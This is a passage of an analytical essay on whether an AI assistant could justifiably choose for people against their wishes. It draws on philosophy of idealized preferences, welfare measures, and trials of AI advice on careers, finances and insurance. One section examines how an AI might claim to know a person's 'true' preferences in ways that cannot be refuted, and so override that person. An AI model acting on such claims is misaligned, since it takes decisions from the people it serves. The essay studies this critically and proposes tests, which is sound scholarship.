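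Sobel's reply seems convincing, but it justifies only a limited kind of correction. An assistant that gave Ana a more accurate idea of a sixty-hour week would help her want or reject job B as it really is. The reply wouldn't justify counting what she would want if she were more patient, more ambitious or less attached to her family, unless her current traits were distorting her picture of the jobs.

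### Experiences that change the person who has them

Some information changes the person who receives it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way and changes what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

She argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining the outcomes and picking the one they prefer. Before having a child, a woman can't know what it will be like for her, so she can't say how much she would value it. Afterward she can, but her preferences may have changed. Fully informing her would require giving her the experience, which could change the preferences we were trying to learn.

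One reply is to ask people who have already made the choice. Railton expects people with similar characters and circumstances to have similar values, so an AI with records of thousands of people like Ana might forecast her reaction to job B better than she could. Paul objects that someone who decides only on such evidence sets aside their own point of view.

Even a perfect forecast can leave the question open. Like Mary with her insurance plans, Ana might come to prefer whichever job she had taken, and the AI would still have to choose between her current preferences and those she would form in each job. On Railton's definition, what is good for someone at a given time depends on facts that exist at that time, which favors Ana's current preferences. But he leaves aside questions about how interests change, and it isn't obvious why Ana's values today should outweigh those she will have for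 the next thirty years.

### When improved versions disagree

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also writes about AI, thinks that even people who aren't facing a transformative choice may have no single set of idealized preferences. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in one place in its code. The programmers could make Clippy much more intelligent and check that the goal was still there, but they wouldn't need to idealize Clippy to learn its goal, because they could read it in the code.

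A person's desires, habits and principles often conflict, and idealization is supposed to turn them into a coherent set of values. On this view, the result defines the person's true values, so there is nothing independent to check it against. Different procedures might well produce different results. For example, Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist's ideal self would be an egoist if full information includes the novel, but an altruist if reading it counts as brainwashing.

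Something would have to determine which procedure is right, and Carlsmith considers three candidates:

- **The facts.** They can tell the person what each option is like, but not how to weigh a strong intuition against a simple principle, or one desire against another.
- **The person's current views about how to improve themselves.** These views may also conflict, and using them as the final standard would mean that nobody could ever be wrong about them.
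- **The ideal self's approval.** This is circular and too easy to get. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with tiny flowing mirrors that compute something non-conscious, which he can explain only as "kind of like happiness". The actual Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. He doesn't see what would make it true that the galaxy-sized version understands his values better, rather than having lost touch with them.

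The most hopeful reply is that the procedures might agree in the end. Railton gives this some support by noting that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do, but he admits it is a "big if" whether the order in which people learn things makes no difference. Some disagreement is also acceptable. No plausible version of Carlsmith would spend his life eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake even if the versions disagree about much else.

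Carlsmith accepts that much, but he concludes that ideal selves can only be possible advisers. The actual person still has to decide which of them to listen to, and that decision partly creates the person's values.

### Choosing among ideal selves

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) tries to turn this conclusion into a definite standard. The example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, close relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information, she might become a marine biologist, a conservationist, a climate scientist or a green-technology investor. She might also become an eco-terrorist, if that life would satisfy her desires as well as the others would. Each ideal self is coherent and well informed, but they give different advice, and some would find each other repulsive.

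One solution is to let the ideal selves vote. In a Borda count, for instance, each would rank the options, giving no points to the last, one point to the next and so on. Greenie should then take the option with the most points. Horne suspects that extreme lives would usually lose and that the technical problems of voting can be solved. But Greenie could never work out the result in practice. The result might also leave her unmoved, because the ideal selves who voted for the winner could have incompatible reasons. That would weaken the connection between people's reasons and their motivation, one of the view's main attractions.

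Horne therefore prefers a solution modeled on trusteeship. Greenie should do what the ideal self she would choose to be, if she could see them all, would want her to do. This leaves the final choice to the confused person whose errors were the reason for idealizing, but Horne answers that idealization has already removed those errors from every candidate, so whichever one she chooses will be well informed.

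This makes the actual person part of the standard, but their choice is still hypothetical, since nobody can survey all their ideal selves. The choice also has to come out the same way each time. Horne acknowledges that if Greenie's choice among the selves were indeterminate too, the original problem would remain. This seems a serious risk, because people's choices often depend on how the options are ordered or described.

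### When neither option is better

A single well-informed person can also fail to rank two options. Philosophers call options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual test is to improve one of them slightly. If Ana thought the jobs were exactly equal, another $500 a year at job A should make her prefer it. If she still can't rank the jobs after that change, they weren't equal.

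Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a fully informed Ana gives job A 8 points for family and 4 for career, and gives job B 4 for family and 9 for career. She thinks that family should count for somewhere between 40% and 70% of the total, and no further information would narrow the range. The table shows job B's total minus job A's at each end of it:

| Job A's career score | Family counts for 40% | Family counts for 70% | Which is better |
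|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the actual offer) | +1.4 | −1.3 | Neither |
| 5 (slightly improved) | +0.8 | −1.6 | Neither |
| 7 (much improved) | −0.4 | −2.2 | Job A |

With the actual offer, the loss from human authority could be anything from −1.3 to +1.4, depending on the weight. More intelligence or data wouldn't help the assistant narrow this range, because it describes Ana's values rather than ignorance about them.

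Under the most cautious definition, one option is better than another only if it ranks higher at every weight the informed person would accept. Like Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, this definition leaves many pairs of options unranked. An assistant that took job B for Ana would, by this definition, be neither making a mistake nor choosing better than her.

How often this happens depends on how common incommensurability is. Horne quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who believes that people usually have several reasonable options. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, holds that when the reasons people already have don't settle a choice, they can create new ones by committing to an option. If she is right, job A may become better for Ana because she commits to it, and an assistant couldn't have discovered that in advance.

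### How an AI could claim to know better

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described in 2004 what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Commenting on the 2013 essay, he explained how an AI could begin to work this out for one person. It would build an accurate model of how they make decisions, separating what they value from what they believe. Then it would replace the beliefs in the model with its own, more accurate ones and run the model again. If someone reached for a glass of bleach, thinking it was water, the AI would conclude that they wanted water.

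Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest simulating many versions of the person, developed from different times and along different paths, and having them vote and trade with each other. They expect this to avoid several of Sobel's objections, since no single version has to live every life. But both methods need a mistake model to separate values from errors, and people would agree on that model far more readily in the case of the glass of bleach than in the case of Ana's jobs.

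An AI's claim about someone's informed preference is also very hard to refute. If Ana chooses job A, that disproves a prediction that she will choose job B, but not a claim that she would want job B with full information, because she doesn't have full information. If she protests, or takes job B and regrets it, the assistant can say that she still doesn't know enough. The claim could be true, but someone who wanted to control Ana's life could make it just as easily.

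### What would count as evidence

The most direct test is to give people the missing information and see whether they change their minds. Before the test begins, the assistant should state which facts matter to Ana, what she will choose once she knows them, and what result would show it was wrong. Otherwise it can always reply that she needs more information. If it says that a week of shadowing someone at job B would change her mind, and she still wants job A after the week, its prediction was wrong.

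If Ana changes her mind, that isn't enough to confirm the claim, because the assistant may have persuaded her instead of informing her. It would be better for her to get the facts from someone who doesn't know which job the assistant favors. In a study with many people, researchers could give some the facts the assistant identified as decisive and others equally accurate facts it identified as irrelevant. If both groups changed their minds equally often, the assistant would have been wrong about what they were missing. Even a careful test can disturb what it measures, as Railton warns, because giving people information may alter their psychology in other ways.

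Agreement between several idealizations is weaker evidence, but an AI can check for it without involving Ana. It could present the facts to simulated Anas in different orders, start from her views at different ages, and try different ways of resolving conflicts among her preferences. If nearly all the simulated Anas preferred job B, the result would at least not depend on one arbitrary procedure.

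The trouble is that simulations from the same model tend to share its errors. If n results have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 100 simulated Anas and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. They might also be repeating what the model would recommend to anyone, as the digital twins of Peng and colleagues tended to do. A useful check would therefore be to run the simulations without any information about Ana. If they still preferred job B, their agreement would show little about her.

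The third kind of evidence is a record of predicting what people conclude after they have learned more and had time to think. This is harder than the digital twins' task of predicting answers from people who had learned nothing new. It also needs careful scoring, because most people may not change their minds. Suppose 100 people make a choice, spend a month learning more about their options and choose again, and 20 of them switch. An AI that predicts no change for everyone is right 80% of the time.

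Now suppose another AI predicts that 30 people will switch, and 15 of them do. It has missed 5 who switched and wrongly named 15 who didn't, so it is also right 80% of the time. If it had overruled those 30 people at the start, it would have given 15 of them the option they later preferred and taken that option away from the other 15. When the stakes are equal, an AI does better than the people it overrules only if it is right about more than half of them. Its accuracy about everyone else doesn't matter, because it leaves their choices alone.

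A good record would be a reason to take the assistant seriously when it says that Ana will change her mind about job A. This reason would be strongest for the kinds of choice in the test, and for changes that come from learning facts within a month. It would be much weaker for claims about what she would want after ten years in job B, because the assistant would then be predicting the judgment of someone the job had partly shaped.

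## Welfare measures: health, money and well-being

A welfare measure scores choices by results such as changes in people's health, savings and mood. Researchers can check these results after people follow an AI's advice, whereas nobody can check today what Ana would want after ten years in job B. An AI can score higher than the person on such a measure, and nobody has to work out what an idealized Ana would say. Some welfare measures are closer than others to Ana's own standard.

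### Four kinds of measure

Some researchers measure how people feel from moment to moment, for example by asking how pleasant and energetic they feel right now. Adding up these ratings over time would give a total for each of Ana's jobs. The total would include every dull meeting and good dinner, even those she later forgot. It would leave out anything she values that doesn't affect her mood, such as doing work she considers important. The researcher, rather than Ana, usually decides to count only her feelings.

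Life satisfaction is a judgment rather than a feeling. A typical survey asks people how satisfied they are, all things considered, with their life as a whole. Ana decides what to consider, so this measure comes closest to her own standard of the four kinds. Her answers still leave out things that matter to her but that she doesn't know about, and they may adapt to her circumstances, as Mary's did to her insurance plan.

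Objective outcomes include blood pressure, savings and years of schooling. An assistant can raise Ana's rating of a conversation by agreeing with her, but it can't improve these outcomes that way. However, they don't show how much each outcome matters to her. Doctors face the same difficulty when they judge the best interests of a patient who can't speak. An outcome is Ana's own standard if she has adopted it as a goal, but not if someone else picked it because it was easy to measure. She has adopted savings as a goal, for example, if she asks an assistant to help her save $20,000 for a deposit on an apartment.

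Economists also compare choices with the best plan that a mathematical model can find. The model specifies what a person values, what they can afford and what might happen to them, so the plan can account for risks and results that are decades away. It doesn't account for anything the modeler left out. The plan is best by Ana's own lights only if the model uses her preferences, which are hard to obtain. Preferences taken from a textbook may not match hers. If the modeler instead infers them from her behavior, assuming that she chooses well, she will tend to score well whatever she does.

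### How life is going and how one choice turned out

Asking Ana how satisfied she is with her life is different from asking whether she is satisfied with her choice of job. Suppose her father falls ill a year after she takes job A. Her life satisfaction drops, but she is more glad than before that she works near her family. Someone who saw only the drop might conclude that she had chosen badly.

But the general question can detect harm that she doesn't blame on the job. If job A slowly makes her bored and lonely, she may rate her life lower while still defending her decision.

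Because general ratings depend on everything else in people's lives, researchers need large groups to detect the effect of one choice. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment that compares two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the number of people in each is about

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how much they vary between people, and δ is the difference between the two groups' average ratings. If people rate their lives out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and some advice raises the average by 0.2, the experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group.

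### Choosing something other than happiness

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, a happiness measure would at least capture what they were aiming for. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested whether they do with 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. They described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Most people answered both questions, but some groups answered only one, in case answering one affected the other.

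One pair of jobs resembles Ana's choice. One pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves time for only six. In Denver, 87% of people gave the same answer to both questions about these jobs. Nearly all the rest would choose the higher pay even though they expected to be happier with more sleep.

Across all the scenarios, choice and expected well-being agreed 83% of the time. Agreement was much lower for some of the decisions that students had described as important in their own lives. The table excludes students who expected to be equally happy either way:

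| Students' choice | Chose what they expected to make them happier | Most common exception |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | None stands out |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% chose the money |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 22% chose the selective college |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% chose the practical career |

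In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favored the money more often when asked what they would choose than when asked what would make them happier. Benjamin and colleagues also had the students compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of what they chose. The next most important aspects were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status.

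Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in students' choices overall, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this to only 41%. But for the choice between a passion and a practical career, adding them raised the figure from 24% to 37%. A happiness score therefore seems a reasonable guide to what people want from a piece of fruit, but less so for a career.

Some psychologists would call the exceptions mistakes, because they think people give too much weight to things like pay and too little to how they will feel. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked the students whether any such choices they had made were mistakes, only 7% said yes, although 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were giving up some happiness for the sake of their family and friends or long-term success. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that scientists,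 rather than the people choosing, may have misunderstood what people want.

The choices were hypothetical, and people can be wrong about what will make them happy, so the study doesn't show how often real choices reduce happiness. In Denver, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11% of the time, compared with 17% for either of two questions about happiness. This fits the idea that life satisfaction is closer to people's own standard, because they can include purpose or family in their judgment.

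### Omitted payoffs

An omitted payoff is something the person cares about that depends on the choice but doesn't count toward the score. If B is the score and O is the value of everything it omits, in the same units, the full difference between the AI's choice and the person's is

[B(a) − B(h)] + [O(a) − O(h)]

Suppose job B pays $15,000 a year more than job A, but only job A is near Ana's family, and she would give up $20,000 a year to live near them. If an AI chooses job B for her, its choice is $15,000 a year better than job A when measured by salary, but $5,000 a year worse when the value she places on living near her family is included. A more intelligent AI that maximized salary would still miss this, and so would a researcher who measured only salary.

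Leaving a factor out of a measure matters only if that factor differs between the options. If both jobs were equally far from her family, leaving distance out of a salary score would not favor either one.

The idea is also easy to abuse, since someone could excuse any bad choice by supposing it had an unmeasured benefit. Ana's claim would be more convincing if, before seeing the salaries, she had said how much her family was worth to her. An unmeasured benefit is much less plausible for the needlessly expensive health plans that Bhargava and colleagues studied.

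### A trial of AI advice on personal problems

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tested advice on real problems with 2,302 British adults. In July 2025, each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it, and then talked for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

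The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. In eight, people discussed a personal problem with a model whose instructions varied in how strongly they emphasized safety, whether they called for specific actions or general advice, and whether they included personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control, people chatted with the same model about a hobby or interest.

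Participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, social life, work, mood and general well-being. They answered them before the conversation, immediately after it, and again two to three weeks later, when about 95% of them returned. The researchers combined the answers into a single well-being score. They also asked whether the advice people had followed made them feel better, which is closer to asking about a particular choice.

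| Outcome | Advice on a personal problem | Chat about a hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being immediately afterward | 0.09 lower than the control | |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No clear difference from the control | |
| Whether following the advice made them feel better | No clear difference from the control | |

More than 60% of people said they had followed advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, meaning that it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Giving the adviser personal information raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People whose adviser had this information also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up, but they were still no better off than the people who had discussed hobbies.

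The hobby chat is a demanding control because the control group also spent 20 minutes with a friendly chatbot and filled in the questionnaires again after the same amount of time. None of these factors can therefore account for a difference between the groups. Any of them could have caused an improvement if Luettgau and colleagues had only compared people before and after receiving advice.

The greater improvement in well-being among people who followed the advice shouldn't be taken as evidence that it worked, because people who followed the control's hobby advice also improved more than those who ignored it. Perhaps following almost any advice is good for people, or perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

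Because everyone in the trial talked to the AI, the trial can't show whether talking to it is better than doing nothing. It also can't show whether the AI's choices were better than people's own, because nobody recorded what the participants would have done without the advice. If the AI mostly recommended what they already planned, following its advice would have changed little.

A small average effect can also hide large benefits for a few people. The plausible range for the difference at follow-up was from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. If one participant in twenty had gained half a point from the advice and everyone else nothing, the average would have risen by 0.025, which is within that range.

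The result may not apply to current assistants, which are far more capable than a 2024 model and may remember months of conversations. The trial tested a single conversation, so it doesn't show the effect of weekly advice. Two to three weeks is enough time to try going to bed earlier, but not to find out whether changing careers was a good idea. The participants were not in crisis, and a filter replaced any reply it classed as harmful, so the trial doesn't show that unfiltered advice is safe for vulnerable people.

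Even a perfect measure of well-being could have missed what people wanted from the advice. Someone who asked how to look after an elderly parent might do it well and sleep worse as a result. The questionnaires would record the lost sleep but not the better care. The trial gives good evidence that one session with this model didn't raise average well-being much, and weaker evidence about whether it helped people do what they were trying to do.

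### AI advice on saving and investing

A financial measure, too, has to specify what the money is for, even though money seems easier to score than well-being. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 Americans to describe their finances to an AI and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year from age 22.

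For each year of a simulated life, the researchers took a request written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with those of the simulated person. GPT-5.2 gave advice, and a second model converted it into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew random changes in employment, income and investment returns before moving to the next year.

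The researchers compared the results with a life-cycle model, a standard economic account of how people should spread their spending over their lives. Leaving aside the risk of dying, the model maximizes

E[Σ βᵗ u(cₜ)]

Here cₜ is spending in year t, and u(cₜ) is the value of that spending to the person, which rises more slowly as spending increases. The discount factor β is how much each year counts compared with the year before. It is usually a little below 1, because people tend to care more about the near future.

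Following the AI's advice would bring most people closer to the model's general principles. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, where people followed the advice every year from the start of their working lives, nearly everyone invested in stocks and almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. A single round of advice to the actual respondents would have raised stock ownership by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

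But the advice was far too thrifty for the model. It would be optimal only for someone with a β of 1.034, who cares more about each year than the one before. Such a person would, at age 25, care 3.8 times as much about the year they turn 65 as about the current year. When the researchers wrote a detailed request themselves, the implied β fell to 0.99, so the advice depended heavily on how people asked. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer AI model, gave almost the same result as GPT-5.2 on the ordinary requests.

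A simpler financial measure, wealth, would reward some of the habits that the life-cycle model treats as faults:

| GPT-5.2's advice | Scored by wealth | Scored by the life-cycle model |
|---|---|---|
| Spend well below income throughout working life | Better | Too much saving at normal levels of patience |
| Withdraw no more than 4% of savings a year in retirement | Better | Too little spending in retirement |
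| Cut spending by about half after losing a job | Better | Unnecessary for people with enough savings |

Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the AI might be paternalistic, setting high targets because people tend to save less than they are told to. The March 2026 draft of *AI Financial Advice* also suggested that the advice might work as a commitment device, helping people save more than they otherwise would. Either could help someone who wants to save but keeps failing. Both would be a poor fit for one survey respondent, a 25-year-old with about $80,000 in savings who wanted to go out more and "enjoy my life" but struggled to justify spending.

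GPT-5.2 did respond to this wish when it answered a version of the request that included a simulated person's finances. It suggested putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. But the simulation recorded only total spending, so it counted a dollar spent on an evening with friends the same as a dollar of rent and omitted the payoff from seeing friends.

The model also gives no value to money left to children, although few people mentioned inheritances in their requests. It assumes everyone retires at 65, so it can't measure the benefit to someone who saves hard to stop working at 55. It accounts for financial risk, but not for the worry of watching the stock market fall, which might be why some people prefer a savings account that earns less.

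Payoffs that a measure omits also affect how to interpret differences between groups. In the simulations, requests written by women led to about 5% less wealth at age 60 than requests written by men, mainly because the AI recommended a smaller share of stocks. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock funds came from what men and women wrote. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) describes the wealth difference as leaving women poorer, but some people ask for safety, which comes with a lower expected return.

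The remaining third appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical requests. That part is harder to defend as serving a woman by her own lights, since she has said she wants the same things as a man. It might reflect a reasonable inference from women's longer life expectancy or a stereotype. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports Choukhmane as saying that there are no clear benchmarks for how such advice should vary between people.

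The study therefore supports only the conclusion that AI advice could help many people who have little savings and want more, if they follow it. The simulation can't show how many would follow it, or whether those who saved the recommended amount would be glad they had.

### Recommended insurance plans

In *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) observed what people chose in a trial of advice on drug insurance. They recruited 1,185 older Californians with drug coverage through Medicare, the American public health insurance program. At the end of 2016, participants could choose among 22 private plans for 2017.

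The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group received a reminder and links to public resources. A second group could use software that listed every plan with its government quality rating and an estimate of its total cost for the person's own prescriptions. The third group had the same software with an "expert" score for each plan and the top three labeled as recommended.

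The score was a weighted average of estimated cost and the quality rating, so it added a judgment about how much cost and quality should each count, but no new facts about the plans. The version with the score increased the share of people who switched plans by 10 percentage points, or 36%, compared with the control group. The version without the score had a somewhat smaller effect. A Stanford University summary of *How do humans interact with algorithms?* reports that the software also led to greater cost savings, more time spent choosing and more satisfaction with the process.

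People can be satisfied with the process of choosing a plan without being satisfied with the plan itself, and a plan that saves them money is not necessarily a better choice. Plans also differed in which pharmacies they covered, whether they offered mail order, and how good their customer service was. The quality rating reflected some of these differences but weighted them the same for everyone. The cost estimate covered only the drugs people were already taking, unless they entered others. Someone who expected to need an expensive new drug, or who relied on a pharmacist within walking distance, could therefore have good reason to reject the recommended plan.

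This is why economists have disagreed about earlier studies of the same insurance market. Abaluck and Gruber concluded that older adults give too much weight to premiums and too little to what they will spend on drugs. Ketcham and colleagues replied that some of these apparent errors might reflect plan features that researchers can't easily observe, such as customer service. If so, an AI that corrected these choices would take away something people had paid for.

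The group without visible scores provides better evidence that the software helped people by their own lights. These people saw costs they hadn't known about and decided for themselves how much the costs mattered, although the software still listed the highest-scoring plans first. The additional effect of the recommendations is harder to interpret, because people may have been unsure how to weigh cost against quality and welcomed the help, or they may have deferred to the label.

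Bundorf and colleagues think that such advice can change people's beliefs about their own preferences, so the advice may have created some of the preferences behind the new choices. They also doubt that learning each person's weights from the choices of similar people would solve the problem. That method would replace the expert's preferences with those of other customers, but also copy those customers' mistakes.

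## Counting the act of choosing

Two people in Bundorf and colleagues' trial could have ended up with the same drug plan, one by comparing the costs and deciding for herself, the other by taking whatever the software recommended. They would score the same on a measure of savings, because savings depend on the plan and not on who chose it.

A benchmark can also count who did the choosing. Its score then depends on both the option x and the chooser. When the AI and the person would pick the same option, the cost of human authority is

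B(x, AI) − B(x, person)

Even when the person ends up with the same thing, having the AI choose it can be better or worse than having the person choose it, if the benchmark counts who chose. The two are always equal on a benchmark that ignores who chose.

In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1988) gives the example of wanting to choose his wife's anniversary present himself. If all that mattered were whether she liked it, he should let her pick it. But choosing it himself shows his feelings and his memory of what she likes, so the same present would be worth less to him if an assistant had picked it.

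Predicted choice and objective outcomes such as savings leave out the act of choosing. Reported satisfaction and life satisfaction can include it, since Ana might rate job A higher if she picked it herself. That would be a bias against the assistant only if the aim were to measure the job alone. Idealized preferences can also include the act of choosing, if a fully informed Ana would still want to make the choice herself.

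### Why choices can't show what choosing is worth

Economists usually learn what people want from what they choose. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that this breaks down when choosing itself makes people feel guilty, proud or anxious. They borrow an example from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which a woman has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She is selfish, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Some invented numbers show what follows:

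| Who decides | Division | Money for her | Guilt | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does | Equal split | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| She does | Everything for her | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| Someone else | Equal split | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Someone else | Everything for her | 10 | 0 | 10 |

She splits the money equally whenever the decision is hers. An assistant that had learned from her choices would do the same, although she would much rather it gave her everything. Offering to decide for her doesn't reveal this preference, because if she knows the other party will give her all the money, accepting the offer makes her responsible again, so she declines.

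The same problem arises for any set of options X. Someone's choices show which option is best for her given that she faces X. If we add the same amount, W(X), to the value of every option in X, she will still choose the same one. We therefore can't infer W(X) from her choices, and W(X) includes whatever it is worth to her to be the one choosing. Bernheim and colleagues prove that asking people to choose whether to choose doesn't solve the problem, however many layers of such choices researchers observe. Researchers can solve it only by assuming that feelings about choosing stop at some layer, and they can't test that assumption by observing choices.

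Asking people how happy they are captures how choosing feels, but their answers depend on the wording of the question. Bernheim and colleagues imagine Norman, who scores 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher is better. If he rates his happiness at 4 and his satisfaction at 5, he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue in the first rating and half the weight in the second. We can't tell from either rating which weights match what he wants.

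Their solution combines the two methods. They ask people what feelings each option brings, and use those people's choices to estimate how much each feeling matters to them. They then apply those weights to situations in which someone else chooses.

### The same split, chosen by a person or a computer

Bernheim and colleagues tried this in 2021 with about 2,700 people online. In one part, participants divided a few dollars with a stranger. For instance, they could choose $2 each, or $4 for themselves and nothing for the stranger. In another part, a computer imposed the same divisions, and the stranger would learn that the participant wasn't responsible. Participants rated their guilt, pride and five other feelings in each case, and the researchers converted the results into dollars.

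People were better off with a division when the computer had picked it than when they had picked it themselves. The difference averaged $1.03 for the less equal divisions and $0.37 for the more equal ones, which is large when the most anyone could get from these divisions was $4. Unsurprisingly, people felt less guilty about taking $4 when the computer had given it to them. They were also better off when the computer picked the more equal divisions, even though they felt more pride when they had chosen those themselves.

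Part of the reason is that people who choose also see what they are giving up. For participants who saw the option the computer didn't choose, the advantage of having the computer choose shrank to a statistically insignificant $0.17 for the more equal divisions but was still $0.76 for the less equal ones. This suggests that taking more than the stranger is a burden mostly because people have to make the choice themselves, and that being fair is a burden in large part because they know the alternative.

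People's own choices were also a misleading guide to what they would want the computer to do. The gain from a fairer division was $0.80 larger when they chose it than when the computer imposed it. An AI that copied their generosity would overestimate how much they wanted a fairer division.

But the stakes were tiny, and another person stood to lose, which is when guilt is most likely. The computer also wasn't an adviser that claimed to know what participants wanted. Bernheim and colleagues therefore ran surveys in March 2025 about more important decisions. In one, 58% of people said they avoid thinking about financial decisions because of the emotions involved, and 33% said the same of career decisions. In a second survey, 71% said their careers would go better if they spent more time on such decisions. Nearly half of this group gave anxiety, feeling overwhelmed or the complexity of the task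 as a reason they didn't. For people like these, an assistant that took over the decision could be a relief.

The effect reversed for a rule that would restrict people. Bernheim and colleagues described a higher penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early, 30% instead of 10%, as a way to help with self-control. Of the 482 people who answered, 44.0% said it would make them better off if they chose it for themselves, but only 19.3% said so if the government imposed it. The feelings that differed most were anger and irritation.

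That gap probably overstates the value of choosing. Someone who imagines having signed up for a penalty also imagines having a good reason to, whereas the government might impose it on people who don't need it. People may also resent control by an assistant they hired less than control by a government. Still, the results make it hard to assume that choosing for oneself always adds the same value. People may want someone else to make a decision that involves guilt or dread, but still object when someone takes control of their savings.

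Because the method counts only feelings, it also can't detect a loss that the person never notices. If an assistant chose for Ana and let her believe that the choice was hers, she would feel as proud as if she had chosen. Anyone who thinks she has still lost something needs a benchmark that includes more than her feelings.

### The price of keeping control

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment that measured the monetary value people place on control. The experiment was designed to separate the desire to decide from the desire for a better result, because people usually keep a decision for both reasons.

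Subjects were paired, and one member of each pair got the right to run a project. Whoever ran it chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The person with the right could keep it or pass it to their partner, and had to name the minimum effort the partner must make for the handover to go ahead. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to the person with the right.

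Each arrangement amounts to a lottery with known prizes and chances. Bartling and colleagues later had the same people value both lotteries with no decision right attached. If people had cared only about the payoffs, the two values would have been equal. On average, the lottery from giving up control was worth about 17% more, which means people kept a gamble worth $10 to them until the alternative was worth nearly $12.

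The partner was a stranger with interests of their own and the sums were small, so the result doesn't mean an AI must be 17% better than Ana before she would let it choose her job. Bernheim and colleagues also object that this is another choice about whether to choose. Someone might keep control to avoid feeling guilty about shirking, or might feel differently about control they took than about control they were given. The 17% measures what people would give up to keep a right when asked, which may differ from how much worse off they would be if they had never had it.

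People in other countries also pay to keep control. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested three possible motives in experiments in France and Japan: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. People who want to rely on themselves have as much reason to refuse to let an AI choose for them as to refuse a person, whereas people who mainly disliked being subject to another person's will might mind an AI less.

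### What people would hand over to an AI

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They showed each person nine tasks from different parts of life, such as booking travel or coping with distress, and asked how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

Only 15.0% of the answers were "the entire amount", and 16.0% were "none". The rest fell in between, with large differences between subjects:

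| Area of life | Would hand over the entire task | Would hand over none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

Respondents were most willing to hand over communication, where 25.3% of answers were for handing over the entire task. But some Claude users regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them.

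People who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, but trust in the AI was a much stronger predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. On the five-point scale of how much to delegate, answers were 0.47 points higher for each additional point of trust, and only 0.08 points lower for each additional point of worry about fulfillment. These are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, but they suggest that much of the reluctance to delegate is about how well the AI would do the job.

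Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One respondent, for example, wanted an AI to arrange appointments but seek approval before confirming them. But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. That figure is weak evidence of whether people want the final say, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, and people who didn't mention approval may have taken it for granted. The respondents were also judging imaginary agents, and 61.9% of them already had a positive view of AI.

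### Which reasons for choosing a better predictor removes

Scanlon gives three reasons why people want things to depend on their own choices. These reasons help explain why trust matters so much to delegation but isn't the only thing that matters.

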